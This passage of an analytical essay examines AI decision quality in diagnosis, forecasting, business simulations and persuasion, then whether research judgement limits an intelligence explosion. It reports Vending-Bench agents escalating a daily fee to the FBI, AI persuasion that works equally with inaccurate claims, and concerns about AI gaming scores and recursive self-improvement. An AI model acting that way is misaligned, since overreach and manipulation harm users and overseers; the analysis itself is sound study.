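The gain from consistency in Goldberg's study was small, though, and a formula modelled on an expert repeats the expert's mistakes as consistently as the good judgement. It also can't take account of facts that aren't among its inputs. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula's prediction.

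Language models can take the broken leg into account, but by default they aren't as consistent as a formula. Their output is usually partly random, so two copies can give different answers to the same question. The obvious remedy is to ask many copies and average their answers.

### Why a thousand copies aren't a thousand experts

Averaging removes only part of the error. Suppose n equally good judges estimate the same quantity. Each one's error consists of a bias that they all share and a random part with variance σ², and the random parts of any two judges correlate at ρ. The sum of the random parts then has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, and adding the square of the bias gives

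expected squared error = bias² + σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the last term shrinks as n grows. For example, judges estimating how many weeks a project will take might be 3 weeks too optimistic on average, with a standard deviation of 10 weeks. The table shows the expected squared error of their average estimate.

| Judges | Unrelated random errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
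| 10 | 19 | 46 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 39.7 | 99.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 39.1 | 99.0 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the first ten judges achieve nearly all of the possible gain. Even infinitely many would leave an error of 39, with 9 from the shared bias and 30 from random errors that the judges have in common. Ten judges whose errors correlate at only 0.1 would do better, with an error of 28. The errors of copies of one model are likely to correlate more strongly than that, because the copies learned from the same data in the same way.

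Combining different models can work well, though adding more does not always help. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as that of a human crowd. In a spring 2026 tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus, the best AI bot scored 4.51 points per question below a team of professional forecasters. Teams of two to ten of the best bots were only about 2 points behind the professionals, but larger bot teams did worse than these smaller ones.

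The formula can't explain that decline, because it assumes that every judge is equally good. Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each new one was weaker than those already in the team. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots together were almost level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 was 12 points behind.

Besides voting, copies can read different documents, test different plans and look for flaws in one another's work. Human teams in the forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied gained from sharing information in this way. Dividing up the work might also reduce the shared bias, if one copy finds a fact that the others would have missed. But the copies won't catch a mistake that they all find convincing, no matter how many times they check.

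### Do language models share human biases?

Language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up human biases along with human knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 30,000 questions, and found every bias in at least some of the models. *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two versions of ChatGPT on 18 biases that affect business decisions and found human-like errors in nearly half of the experiments. The newer version was more accurate on problems with a clear mathematical answer, but sometimes more biased when the answer depended on preferences, such as how much risk to accept.

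Anchoring seems hard to remove. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Lou and Sun found that irrelevant numbers in a question influenced the models' estimates. Telling the models to ignore the numbers or to reason step by step was not enough to prevent this.

Training can also introduce biases that people don't have. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, presented moral dilemmas to models and to representative samples of Americans. The models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people showed no such tendency. A model might therefore answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?", giving opposite advice about the same situation. Models without the extra training that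 turns them into chatbots didn't show the same pattern, so the biases probably came from that training.

These experiments used models that are well over a year old, and today's may do much better. Good scores on the classic problems would prove little, though, because the problems and their answers appear in many textbooks used to train the models. New, unpublished problems are a better test.

Framing effects are also easier to detect in a machine than in a person. A person who has heard that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate can't forget it before considering the 10 per cent death rate, but an operator can give each description to a separate copy of a model and see whether the advice changes. This test takes little effort, but someone has to think to run it, and it doesn't reveal an error that both descriptions produce.

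### Diagnosis

Medicine provides some of the strongest evidence that AI can already make better decisions than trained people. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, which the company published in *Science*. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts working together on a case. It starts without all the facts and has to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when it has enough information to name the disease.

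Park (2026), in the Korean news report *Better than a doctor*, gives the main figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with textbooks and Internet searches | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a second, more typical set of cases from American emergency departments, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the doctors 47 per cent. It also weighed the likely value of each test against its price. Park reports that it avoided unnecessary tests and that its estimated cost per diagnosis was between a third and a half that of existing systems. The system therefore seems not only to have recognised more diseases but also to have chosen its tests well.

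Microsoft had reported a similar result in 2025, with 85.5 per cent for the AI and 20 per cent for 21 doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those doctors had worked without textbooks or colleagues, which no real doctor has to do. The new figures partly support this objection, since reference materials raised the doctors' score by 14 percentage points, but a gap of 47 points remained.

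But the doctors were generalists. Park cites the news site TechCrunch, which pointed out that hospitals normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams. Nobody has shown that the system beats the best available specialist, so these results don't yet meet the standard for a superhuman decision. The gap was also smaller on the emergency cases, as one would expect if much of the advantage comes from memory, because knowing thousands of rare diseases helps most when the patient has one.

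All of this happened in a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Real patients forget symptoms, tests take time, and a doctor may need to start treatment before the diagnosis is certain. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

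### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that in many important tasks, most of the remaining error is unavoidable and people are already close to the limit. As examples that others could check, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

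In the Metaculus tournaments, ten professional forecasters compete as a team against the ten best bots. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
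| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots showed no clear improvement for a year and then almost caught up with the professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the difference between them in the latest tournament was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

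The spring results also suggest that people and machines win in different ways. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the 99 questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots beat the professionals on questions that asked for a number and lost to them on those with a yes-or-no answer or a list of options. These groups were small, with only 21 numerical questions, so the pattern may not last.

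A second comparison had a similar result. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions generated from data, such as future share prices, and questions taken from prediction markets. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events.

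But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, about different events. The institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was, and it accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a fixed set of past human forecasts is not the same as people competing now. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that companies enter many AI systems, and that one of them will eventually beat the human score by luck.

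Forecasters on ForecastBench can see the current market price when they answer a market question, so they could simply copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none reliably beat the price, not even Cassi's system or the superforecasters. So matching superforecasters on these questions partly means knowing when not to change the market's estimate.

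Forecasts of football matches show a similar result. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast 104 matches. The best had an average Brier score of 0.497, and the bookmakers' final odds scored 0.498. Giving a home win, a draw and an away win equal chances would have scored 0.667. No difference between the models was statistically significant. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies such a result if the odds are already close to the limit, although 104 matches are too few to detect a small advantage.

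In competitions between individuals, AI has come closer to winning outright. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup, with AI systems in five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. Such rankings depend heavily on which competitors are counted. In the spring cup, a general-purpose model with a simple search tool came 33rd among 1,130 people, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. It was still 33rd when compared only with the 54 people who had answered most of the questions, which put it in the bottom half.

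Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, although *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes their predictions as already falsified or soon to be. The bots have matched trained people but haven't outperformed them. The prediction will fail if the bots keep improving at close to the past year's pace. If they stay close to the best human teams for several years, that will be good evidence that people were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

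### From forecasts to decisions

A decision-maker needs to know what would happen under each option, not just what will probably happen. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions in November 2026, though they were waiting for better data.

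Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a company's market is weak half of the time and strong the other half. In a weak market, the company cuts prices 80 per cent of the time, and the chance that its sales fall is 60 per cent with a cut and 70 per cent without one. In a strong market, it cuts prices only 20 per cent of the time, and the chance that its sales fall is 10 per cent with a cut and 20 per cent without one. A price cut therefore reduces the risk of falling sales by 10 percentage points in either market.

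A forecaster who knows only that the company has cut its prices should say that sales have a 50 per cent chance of falling (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10). If the company hasn't cut them, the forecast should be 30 per cent (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20). Both forecasts are accurate, but a manager who used them to set prices would wrongly conclude that price cuts hurt sales. The cuts look bad because the company makes most of them when the market is already weak.

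AI might handle this better than people, since it could make a separate forecast for every combination of relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team. But somebody has to choose the right conditions, and the forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. Alexander describes one way around this. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

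Experience in one field doesn't guarantee good forecasts in another, either. Human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, before the end of the year. Alexander says they have made the same kind of mistake every year.

### Running a business

Running a business takes thousands of connected decisions, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this with a simulated vending machine. An AI agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee, none of which is difficult on its own.

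The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock. A person doing the same task finished with $844, a gain of $344. But in the model's worst run, it sold nothing and ended with less than it started with. Some runs went wrong when an agent misread a delivery date, concluded that the business was failing and never recovered. In one case, an agent tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Few owners would want a manager that occasionally fails in these ways, even if its average result is better than a person's.

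In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Staff talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. When a customer offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, it didn't accept. A model trained to be helpful may be easy for customers to exploit, even if it can explain pricing well. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped making losses.

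AI was improving quickly at a harder version of the simulation but still had much room to improve. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. Andon Labs, which runs the test, estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Later models have probably closed part of that gap. But the $63,000 is a calculation, and nobody has shown that a skilled person would reach it.

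### Persuasion

The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has fared worse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. People in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how many more points the AI moved their ratings than each group of human persuaders did.

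| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasiveness barely improved. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

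When the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slow as the debaters', it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words at a time with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when restricted. The number of claims explained most of the differences in persuasiveness, for people as well as for machines. So the AI won because it could say much more, and it didn't need a better sense of what to say. This is a direct example of Bostrom's speed advantage.

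The AI also raised more money in a separate experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

These results don't strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who were writing about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy or giving away a few pence requires little or no sacrifice. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested. But the more general claim, that human persuaders are already near the limit, now looks wrong, at least for text conversations.

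How good a decision is depends on the goal, and here the goal was to change minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. An AI that chooses very well how to persuade people could therefore lead them to make worse decisions.

### Strange intelligence

The same kind of system can beat world-champion debaters and give away a shop's profits. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people don't expect. Even within a single field, a system may have a brilliant insight and then make an error that hardly any person would make.

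They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so one reasonable scoring system might rank a machine above a person while another ranks it below. They therefore argue that it's a mistake to imagine AI moving up a single scale from below human level to above it. On this view, there may never be a "human-level machine" with roughly human abilities in every area, because by the time AI matches people at their strongest skills, it will be far ahead at others.

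Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a usually reliable image-recognition program mistakes the object for something else. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite later research suggesting that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. People also make odd mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack intelligence.

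So neither a ridiculous mistake nor a high IQ score proves whether a system makes good decisions overall. Chalmers warned that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel probably go too far when they dismiss any single scale of intelligence. Scores on different AI benchmarks tend to rise together, which is why Epoch's index can summarise 37 of them reasonably well. Most real decisions also have a goal that determines which abilities matter. A hospital needs to know whether its patients would do better with an AI than with a doctor, not which is more intelligent in general. But their view explains why the hospital can't learn this from the AI's results in mathematics or law.

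### Which machine decisions are already superhuman?

Machines clearly decide better than people in chess, where they choose better moves from the same information. The next strongest case is persuasion by text, if the machine can use its full speed. Diagnosis may be another, but AI has yet to be compared with specialists. In forecasting, AI is roughly level with the best people, which is already enough to improve most decisions, because hardly anyone can consult a team of superforecasters. For running a business or predicting the effects of a policy, the evidence doesn't show that AI is better than a capable expert, and some of it suggests AI is worse.

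This pattern seems to depend more on feedback than on difficulty. Naming a rare disease is harder for most people than stocking a vending machine, so difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Medical cases have recorded answers, and developers can check thousands of old forecasts. Business strategy provides far less feedback of this kind.

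How much of the problem arrives in writing also matters. In the diagnosis study, the case file contained everything the AI needed, and it only had to ask. A shop manager has to notice that a supplier has become unreliable or that a customer is taking advantage. Occasional strange errors also do much more damage in long tasks than in separate questions. A wrong diagnosis ended only one simulated case, but a misread delivery date could ruin the rest of the shop's year.

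Johnson, Karimi, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that AI's main weakness is a lack of wisdom. They define wisdom as the ability to cope with problems that are ambiguous, new or impossible to calculate, which often requires knowing the limits of one's own knowledge and looking for other points of view. Their argument fits the vending machine failures well, since an agent that had doubted its reading of the delivery date could have checked it. It fits recent forecasting results less well, because a system can't match superforecasters without a good sense of how uncertain it should be. Developers have evidently trained that skill on questions whose answers soon become known. It is still unknown whether the skill carries over to decisions that can't be checked this way.

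## Does the gap between intelligence and judgement slow a takeoff?

AI research is a series of decisions, so an AI that writes excellent code but chooses experiments poorly will speed up research less than its test scores suggest. How much less depends on how long these decisions take and how many experiments a good decision saves.

### When 30 per cent of the work doesn't speed up

Suppose a project needs 20 experiments, one after another, and each takes five days. Researchers spend a day and a half choosing the experiment and interpreting the result, and three and a half days coding and running it. The project takes 100 days, 30 of them for judgement. If AI makes everything else s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

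1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/s)

When s is 10, the project is 2.7 times as fast. Even if s is infinite, it is only about 3.3 times as fast, so making coding instant rather than ten times as fast adds less than a quarter to the pace. The 30 per cent is only an assumption.

The table shows what happens if judgement improves, or if AI makes up for poor judgement by trying more things.

| What changes | Experiments | Days per experiment | Total days | Speed-up |
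|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding and running take no time | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Choosing and interpreting also take half as long | 20 | 0.75 | 15 | 6.7 |
| Better choices instead halve the number of experiments | 10 | 1.5 | 15 | 6.7 |
| AI makes every choice instantly but needs five times as many experiments, and each runs for 2.4 hours | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, but each experiment runs for two days | 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.5 |

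Running more experiments can replace a lot of judgement when each one is quick. An AI that codes instantly but needs 100 experiments where people need 20 still finishes sooner, as long as each experiment runs for less than about seven hours. If the experiments are long training runs, the same AI is slower than people working without it. Judgement therefore matters most where computing power and training time already limit progress.

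### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted and answered it at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.) Chollet made three main claims:

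1. **Intelligence is always specialised.** By the "no free lunch" theorem, no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a person is good at being a person.
2. **Most human ability comes from culture.** A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had no books and few hard problems to learn from. Today, people with extremely high IQs don't gain extraordinary power over the world, so a superhuman brain wouldn't either.
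3. **Civilisation improves AI, and no single mind does.** People have used tools to build better tools for a long time. New bottlenecks keep appearing, so scientific progress has been roughly linear.

The theorem is a weak basis for the first claim, because "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns. In a world with patterns, a general learner can soon do almost as well as a specialist. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the next toss of an unfamiliar coin. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). If a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, a specialist who knows this predicts 73 per cent from the start. Laplace's rule starts at 50 per cent, but after 146 heads in 200 tosses it gives 147/202, or 72.8 per cent, and it would have adapted just as well to a coin with a different bias.

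Yudkowsky answers the second claim by pointing to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which overtook all human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself. He adds that human brains are all nearly the same, so the careers of a few geniuses can't show what a mind that thought a million times as fast would achieve. On the third claim, he suggests that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast because experiments would hold them back, but that this would still be an enormous change. He also notes that the world economy has grown exponentially, not linearly.

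These replies leave part of the problem unsolved. A Go program can always determine who won and quickly play another game, while testing an idea in a laboratory may take weeks. Exponential economic growth also fits Chollet's picture of a whole civilisation improving together, and it isn't an intelligence explosion. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes Naam's older example of Intel, which used computers with its own chips to design better chips. Despite this feedback loop, Intel's growth slowed as it became larger. Vinding expects that a million times as many programmers would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy.

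In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) takes a position between the two. He agrees that intelligence alone rarely explains why someone had great influence. But he thinks that even a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one.

Chollet's argument is most persuasive when applied to judgement. Researchers learn what is worth trying by running experiments and seeing many of them fail, and published papers seldom describe the failures. An AI that has read every paper may still lack this experience, but a laboratory can supply it by giving the AI records of its past experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models (2026)* found that such records improve a model's predictions of new experiments.

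### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks AI research needs less of this hard-won judgement than people suppose. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier that year, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

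Patel bases this largely on AI's recent results in mathematics, where it is especially good at well-specified problems that reward persistence and connecting ideas from different fields. He argues that such problems matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so an isolated answer may be worth little to them. An AI company wants a model that trains more efficiently or performs better, and it doesn't need to know why a new method works.

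His main example is the transformer, published in 2017. Patel reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to carry information across long passages of text. An AI that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found the right one sooner. But it's much easier to see which ideas belonged together when you know the answer, and one example can't show how many other important ideas are this close to existing ones.

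Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, had argued in August that proving a theorem is not the same as asking a good question. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that settled each one in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by working through the list. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones. They also open new fields, such as probability theory, that let people ask questions nobody could have stated before.

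Ord tries to quantify the value of a question. If a theorem takes 200 bits of information to state, a question about whether it is true already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds only one. This measures how much information the question and answer each contain, but not how hard each was to find. The answer for Fermat's Last Theorem was also one bit, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to find it.

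Ord says there is very little evidence about whether AI is good or bad at asking questions, because nobody has a good test of this skill. Without a test, developers also lack a good way to train it. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to ask powerful questions, and that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does.

Patel is probably right about improvements close to existing methods, and these may be enough for a lot of progress. Ord's argument matters more if such improvements run out and further progress requires a new way of thinking about AI. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects something in between. He thinks AI will be superhuman at the engineering work within a few years, but that this won't make the models dramatically different in nature. Good ideas would then become more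 valuable than good execution.

### The objections Patel answers

Patel (2026) later replied, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, to a reader who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But his argument only requires AI to become very good at one job, AI research, because better AI research produces models that are better at other jobs too.

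Cindy Wu raised a more difficult objection. Before an AI can improve a score, someone has to define a score that measures the right thing and that the AI can't raise by cheating. Wu regards this as most of the work of building AGI. She adds that defining such a score depends on data, which Patel assumes AI will produce.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argues that real breakthroughs improve many scores at once, as the transformer did, though its inventors designed it for translation. A study he paid for found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the gain came from filtering data and generating artificial data, which AI researchers can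 do without expertise in other fields.

This is a good answer for pretraining, where the score is close to what developers want. It is less convincing for research judgement. A laboratory can score one experiment in a day, but may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers commonly distinguish between having ideas and carrying them out. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and the risks and remedies.

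Fifteen of the 25 separated ideas from execution, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was in recognising good ideas, since AI can already produce plenty of them. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

Sixteen of the 25 researchers gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. But only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

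Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched earlier objections fail and may have known about unreleased models. They also had reasons to believe in their employers' plans, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join such companies. Several academics said that scepticism was part of their culture and that talking about an intelligence explosion could harm a career.

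The study is useful for learning participants' reasons for their views, but not for estimating how many researchers hold each view. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited didn't take part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviews also took place before the first direct tests of AI's skill at choosing experiments.

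### Can AI choose and interpret experiments?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report the most direct of these tests in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model, and recruited 24 experts. On each task, a person or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coder always wrote and ran the code, so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each person or model had a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

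Jaffe and Sherburn measured judgement by how much computing time a model saved. If the best expert on a task needed 20 hours of computing time to reach a given score and a model needed 10, the model got a multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

The multiplier has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both trends are possible if the last improvements in a task take a lot of computing time. A model that gets slightly better results can then save many hours, so a rapidly rising multiplier may reflect a smaller gain in what the model can achieve.

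The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress more easily than the best experts could. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 model submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result doesn't clearly support Ord. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to show who would invent something new.

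They hid the scoring method on four tasks to see how the models would do without a clear target. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts were not tested on this harder version. Still, the result gives Wu's objection some support, because much of the models' skill may depend on someone else defining success.

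### Predicting results and choosing directions

A researcher who can predict a result may not need to run the experiment. In June 2025, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* reported that ordinary frontier models did no better than chance at picking the more successful of two research ideas. A system built for the purpose picked correctly 63.6 per cent of the time.

Current models do better at a related task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much each of 288 proposed changes to machine learning programs would alter the program's score. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would go up or down for 82 per cent of the changes. Its predictions explained 49 per cent of the variation in the results, though it underestimated large effects.

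That 49 per cent is enough to be useful. Under a simple statistical model, running only the idea that the AI ranks highest achieves on average √0.49, or 70 per cent, of the best idea's gain over the average idea. A laboratory with ten ideas could therefore get most of the benefit from one experiment instead of ten. Bansal and colleagues didn't test people, so nobody knows whether an expert would have predicted better.

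Developers can train this skill, because every completed experiment provides a right answer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation (2026)* trained small models on 11,488 pairs of ideas whose results were already known. Ord's point about the lack of a training signal therefore applies much more to choosing questions than to choosing between experiments.

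AI does worse when it has to choose a direction for itself. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents access to research published up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI. It then compared the proposals with papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. The agents often picked the same problems as people but seldom the same concrete approaches.

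A proposal that nobody else pursued might be brilliant, so Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to review some of the proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, especially for their chance of success, and the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. However, the test included small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may be weak evidence about the systems that leading laboratories use for their own research.

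### Could better judgement sustain the loop?

The AI Futures Project treats research taste as a separate ability in its forecasting model. The model estimates how much taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general, and whether that could keep progress accelerating after AI has automated coding. If better taste alone is enough to sustain the acceleration, the result is called a "taste-only singularity".

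Jones's equation shows roughly what this takes. Suppose the number of researchers and chips is fixed, and taste doubles c times whenever software efficiency A doubles. If doubling taste makes the same experiments twice as productive, the rate of progress is proportional to A^(1+c−b), where b again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if c is greater than b. With the earlier value of b = 0.4, taste would have to double more than twice for every five doublings of efficiency.

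When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement in a leading laboratory improves as fast as judgement on small tasks with quick, reliable scores. The much slower trend in final results is a good reason to doubt this.

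### Prevent, delay or reshape?

Weak judgement would prevent an explosion only if it stayed weak. In the 30 per cent example, research would then run at 3.3 times its old pace before slowing down as ideas became harder to find. The evidence from TasteVal makes it unlikely that judgement will stay weak in choosing and interpreting experiments, where the best model already seems to match or beat experts on small tasks.

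A delay is more likely, and its length depends on how fast judgement improves. The table assumes that everything except judgement takes no time, that AI starts with the judgement of a human expert, and that each doubling of judgement halves the number of experiments a project needs. It does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Judgement doubles | Pace after one year | Pace after two years |
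|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| Every 14.6 months, like final results in TasteVal | 5.9 times | 10 times |
| Every 3 months, like the multiplier in TasteVal | 53 times | 853 times |

Computing power and training time would limit research long before it reached 853 times its old pace. Judgement would therefore soon stop being the main bottleneck at the fastest rate, but would remain the main bottleneck for years at the slower one.

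Choosing which problems to work on could remain a bottleneck for longer, since nobody has tested AI's skill at it against real results. But people make this choice less often than they choose experiments. If it took 5 per cent of research time and AI did the rest, research could still become up to 20 times as fast.

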